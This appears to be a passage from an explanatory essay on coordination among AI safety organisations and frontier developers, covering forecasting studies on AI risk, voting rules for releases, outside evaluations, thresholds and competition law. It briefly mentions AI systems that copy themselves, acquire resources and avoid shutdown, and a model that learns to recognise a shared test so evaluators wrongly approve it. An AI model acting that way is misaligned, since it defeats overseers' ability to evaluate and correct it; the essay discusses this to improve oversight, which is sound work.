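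People can also work separately for just one task. Four teams working on the Event Horizon Telescope, which produced an image of a black hole, analysed the data in isolation with different methods and then compared their pictures. Because the pictures were similar, the teams could be more confident that they hadn't copied one another's mistakes. AI safety organisations could do the same with a disputed test result. They would need to keep their analyses separate for a few weeks, which is much less demanding than maintaining separate cultures.

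### Sharing predictions or verdicts

When organisations do talk, what they tell one another matters. Hallgren and colleagues also used their combustion simulations to test what happens when the evidence changes and researchers share their predictions, their support for each theory, both or neither.

For 80 rounds, 24 simulated researchers saw evidence that favoured the phlogiston theory. Then the evidence began to favour oxygen, but only four of them could still see it clearly, while the other 20 received very weak signals. The 20 became almost certain of the oxygen theory when researchers shared their support for the theories, but did not get that far in the remaining 520 rounds when researchers kept their support private. Sharing only predictions made the 20 slightly better at predicting but even slower to favour oxygen than if nobody had communicated. The 20 did best when researchers shared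 both their support and their predictions.

Few people have seen the internal evidence of a frontier company, so most of the field is like the 20 less-informed researchers in the simulation. An evaluator such as METR helps them more by stating its overall judgement than by publishing only test scores, particularly when it can't publish the evidence behind that judgement. But the four well-informed researchers in the simulation were right. If they had been wrong, sharing their support would presumably have spread the error just as well. The simulated researchers also reported honestly and did not choose their own experiments, so Hallgren and colleagues do not claim to have shown that keeping several theories improves discovery.

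### Does contact change minds?

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a study in which people who disagreed about AI risk worked together to find the source of their disagreement. In April and May 2023, the institute recruited 11 people who were sceptical about catastrophic AI risk and 11 who were concerned about it. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting general events, and the other two were experts in the field. The concerned participants were all experts recommended by Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and by the effective altruism community.

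Over eight weeks, the participants read background material, made forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The main forecast was the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

| Group | Median forecast before | Median forecast after |
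|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |

Even the small change in forecasts had little to do with persuasion. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that six concerned participants lowered their forecasts. Three of them said they had become more hopeful because politicians and the public had started paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

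Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the result, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Both groups also thought there was about a 90 per cent chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant areas by 2100. They gave similar chances of some severe harm from AI over the next thousand years, with the sceptics at 30 per cent and the concerned at 40 per cent. Much of the disagreement was about timing. The concerned expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450.

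The participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds. The question expected to bring them closest together was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For the median pair of one sceptic and one concerned participant, the answer was expected to narrow the gap from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. Near-term economic effects, though often debated, were not strong cruxes. Evidence that would persuade one side often would not persuade the other, because the concerned mostly wanted to know how alignment research would go, while the sceptics wanted to see lethal technologies or AI systems that sought power in harmful ways.

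The study was small, and people chosen because they disagree strongly may be unusually hard to persuade. Scientists in other fields report changing their minds somewhat more. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34 per cent of the answers described beliefs that had shifted, 24 per cent described no shift, and 41 per cent were too complicated to classify. Several people in this last group had learned the conditions under which their own finding held and those under which their opponent's did.

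Track records have not settled the matter either. In the Forecasting Research Institute's earlier tournament, held in 2022 with 169 participants, both experts and superforecasters underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more badly, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. On four AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the results that occurred an average probability of 9.7 per cent, compared with 24.6 per cent for experts. But across all 38 questions with known answers, the two groups were about equally accurate, and participants' accuracy had almost no relation to their views on existential risk.

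Events may narrow disagreement more than conversation does. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a panel rated the impact it expected AI to have by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 in mid-2025 to 8.06 nine months later, while the superforecasters' rose from 7.50 to 7.89, which halved the gap between them. However, the question was about the size of AI's impact, which could be good or bad, so two people who both expect an 8 may disagree completely about catastrophe.

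### Agreeing on what to do

People who disagree about how likely a catastrophe is can still support the same precaution. One of the sceptics in the 2023 study wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another thought that a 1 per cent chance of losing most of humanity called for the same policies as a 25 per cent chance.

The forecast *AI 2027* describes AI transforming the world within about a decade, while the essay *AI as Normal Technology* expects gradual change like that from earlier inventions. The AI as Normal Technology newsletter explained why a middle ground between the two worldviews is hard to find. The two camps nevertheless wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* together for Asterisk in November 2025. They remained far apart on the future, but jointly supported transparency from developers, independent audits, more government capacity to follow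 the technology, and keeping AI from controlling critical systems on its own. These measures are fairly mild, and agreement on when to stop a release would have been more surprising.

For decisions like that, organisations may have to vote. Suppose the five organisations in the unilateralist's curse example voted instead of each acting alone. As before, the harmful system has a true value one standard deviation below zero, and a beneficial system has a true value one standard deviation above. The table shows how often each would be built under different rules if everyone obeyed the result.

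| Organisations that must be in favour | Harmful system gets built | Beneficial system gets built |
|---|---|---|
| Any 1 | 58% | More than 99% |
| 2 | 18% | More than 99% |
| 3 (a majority) | 3% | 97% |
| 4 | 0.3% | 82% |
| All 5 | 0.01% | 42% |

A majority rule removes most of the danger and blocks few good systems, while a unanimity rule blocks more than half of the good systems. Averaging the five estimates would do slightly better than a majority vote, with 1 per cent and 99 per cent, because it also counts how strongly each organisation feels. The 2022 tournament gives some support for combining judgements. Its median forecast was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's, although it did not beat extending the current trend. But averaging gives organisations a reason to exaggerate, and exaggeration has less effect in a vote.

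A majority vote is the natural choice when the possible harm and the possible benefit are about equal, but with catastrophe they may be far from equal. Each organisation is 5.3 times as likely to be in favour if the system is beneficial as if it is harmful, so a vote of three to two is evidence for building with a likelihood ratio of only 5.3. The ratio is about 149 for four to one and about 4,200 for five to none. If people start out undecided, and a mistaken release would do 1,000 times as much harm as a good release would bring benefit, they should build only if the vote is unanimous. If it would do 10,000 times as much harm, even a unanimous vote would not be enough, and they would need better evidence.

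Who votes matters as much as the voting rule. Companies may overestimate the value of building a system because they expect to profit or because their doubters have left. If all five companies overestimate it by one standard deviation, a majority will permit the harmful system half the time. People with no stake in the product should therefore hold some of the votes.

### What organisations do now

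Companies that build frontier systems do not vote on one another's releases. They have tried looser forms of cooperation, which provide information but rarely give anyone else the power to stop a release.

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own alignment tests on each other's models and published the results. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to help with simulated misuse, while OpenAI's reasoning model o3 behaved at least as well as Anthropic's models overall. A rival has little reason to overlook faults and may run tests the developer had not thought of. But these models were already in use, so the tests could not inform the decision to release them.

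METR's review of Anthropic's risk report also came out in October, well after the July models it covered. To have more effect, an outside evaluator would need to see the evidence before release and be able to block the release. In the voting example, a company acting alone builds the harmful system 16 per cent of the time. If an equally accurate evaluator with independent errors also has to approve, this falls to 2.5 per cent, but the pair blocks a beneficial system 29 per cent of the time instead of 16. If half of the variance in their errors is shared, perhaps because the evaluator works mainly from the company's report, the pair approves the harmful system 6 per cent of the time.

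At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies also agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a system if they could not keep its risk below them. Thresholds have an advantage over voting on the probability of catastrophe, because optimists and pessimists can agree in advance on what to do if a model gets a certain test result. But each company sets its own thresholds and judges whether its own model has crossed them, so the decision still rests on one organisation's estimate.

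The thresholds may also change. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows the company to adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI would first have to acknowledge the change publicly and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Like Moonshot's rule for open-weight models, this makes one company's caution depend partly on another's. A shared threshold would remove this problem only if the least cautious company also accepted it.

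### Enforcement, competition law and secrecy

An agreement can help even if one organisation stays out of it. Suppose four of the five organisations build only if at least three of the four are in favour, while the fifth decides for itself. The chance that somebody builds the harmful system falls from 58 to 17 per cent, and nearly all of the remaining risk comes from the fifth organisation.

This assumes that the outsider is no more optimistic than the others. In practice, the organisation that refuses to join is likely to be the one that most wants to build. If it always has the highest estimate, the agreement leaves the chance at 58 per cent. A voluntary agreement among cautious companies is therefore much weaker than it looks, and a government may have to require the reluctant ones to comply.

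California made a start in September 2025 with SB 53, which requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and allows fines of up to a million dollars if they break it. This makes it harder for companies to quietly abandon their promises, but they still decide what to promise, and the maximum fine is very small compared with the cost of a frontier system. A state law also can't bind a developer that operates entirely abroad.

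Imperfect inspection can still be useful. In the earlier race between two organisations, each preferred to be careful as long as it believed there was less than a one-third chance that its rival would race. Inspectors could keep that race from starting by convincing both sides that cheating was unlikely. If an organisation expects to win everything by cheating once, it and its rivals would need much stronger reassurance about each other.

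American and European competition law both restrict agreements in which competitors hold back their products, and a joint decision to delay a release could look like one. Good intentions may not be a defence. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety. Suspicion of such agreements is reasonable, because companies that vote on each other's releases could use their votes to keep a rival out of the market. Exchanging test methods or warnings about dangerous behaviour is much safer legally than agreeing on launch dates. It would be better for a public authority to set the rule for a joint pause and make the decision, with companies supplying evidence.

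That evidence is often secret. An evaluator could see the confidential results of several companies and give all of them its overall verdict, without revealing details that would help a competitor. Hallgren and colleagues' simulations suggest that such verdicts can be very useful to people who see little evidence themselves. But the companies would all have to trust the same evaluator, and few others could check its verdict for mistakes.

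### A mistake that everyone shares

Independent errors make it more likely that somebody builds a harmful system alone, but they make joint decisions safer. The table gives the chance that five organisations build the harmful system.

| Errors in the five estimates | Any one can build | A majority must agree | All must agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 58% | 3% | 0.01% |
| Half of the variance is common to all | 41% | 11% | 1.5% |
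| Identical | 16% | 16% | 16% |

If every organisation relies on the same test and a model has learned to recognise it, all five may approve the model. Their agreement would look reassuring but would be no stronger evidence than a single opinion. Joint decisions therefore need diversity of research more than separate decisions do. Members of a group that votes on releases should use different tests, designed by different people, and record their own estimates before they hear anyone else's.

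Coates simulated the effect of hiding dissent among ten scientists, whose journal rejected a result if every reviewer thought it supported the theory they considered worse. This usually made the community less likely to agree on the better theory, though it agreed sooner when it did. Hiding dissent reduced accuracy unless the scientists were already well on their way to agreement. Coates suggests that the gain in speed might matter in an emergency such as a pandemic.

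A vote gives much of that speed without hiding anything, because the minority can publish its reasons a few days after the majority decides. A group that withholds a system should also set a date to reconsider and pay somebody to look for evidence that would justify release. Otherwise a mistaken refusal could last for years, since nobody would be using the system and few people would have reason to study whether the refusal was right.
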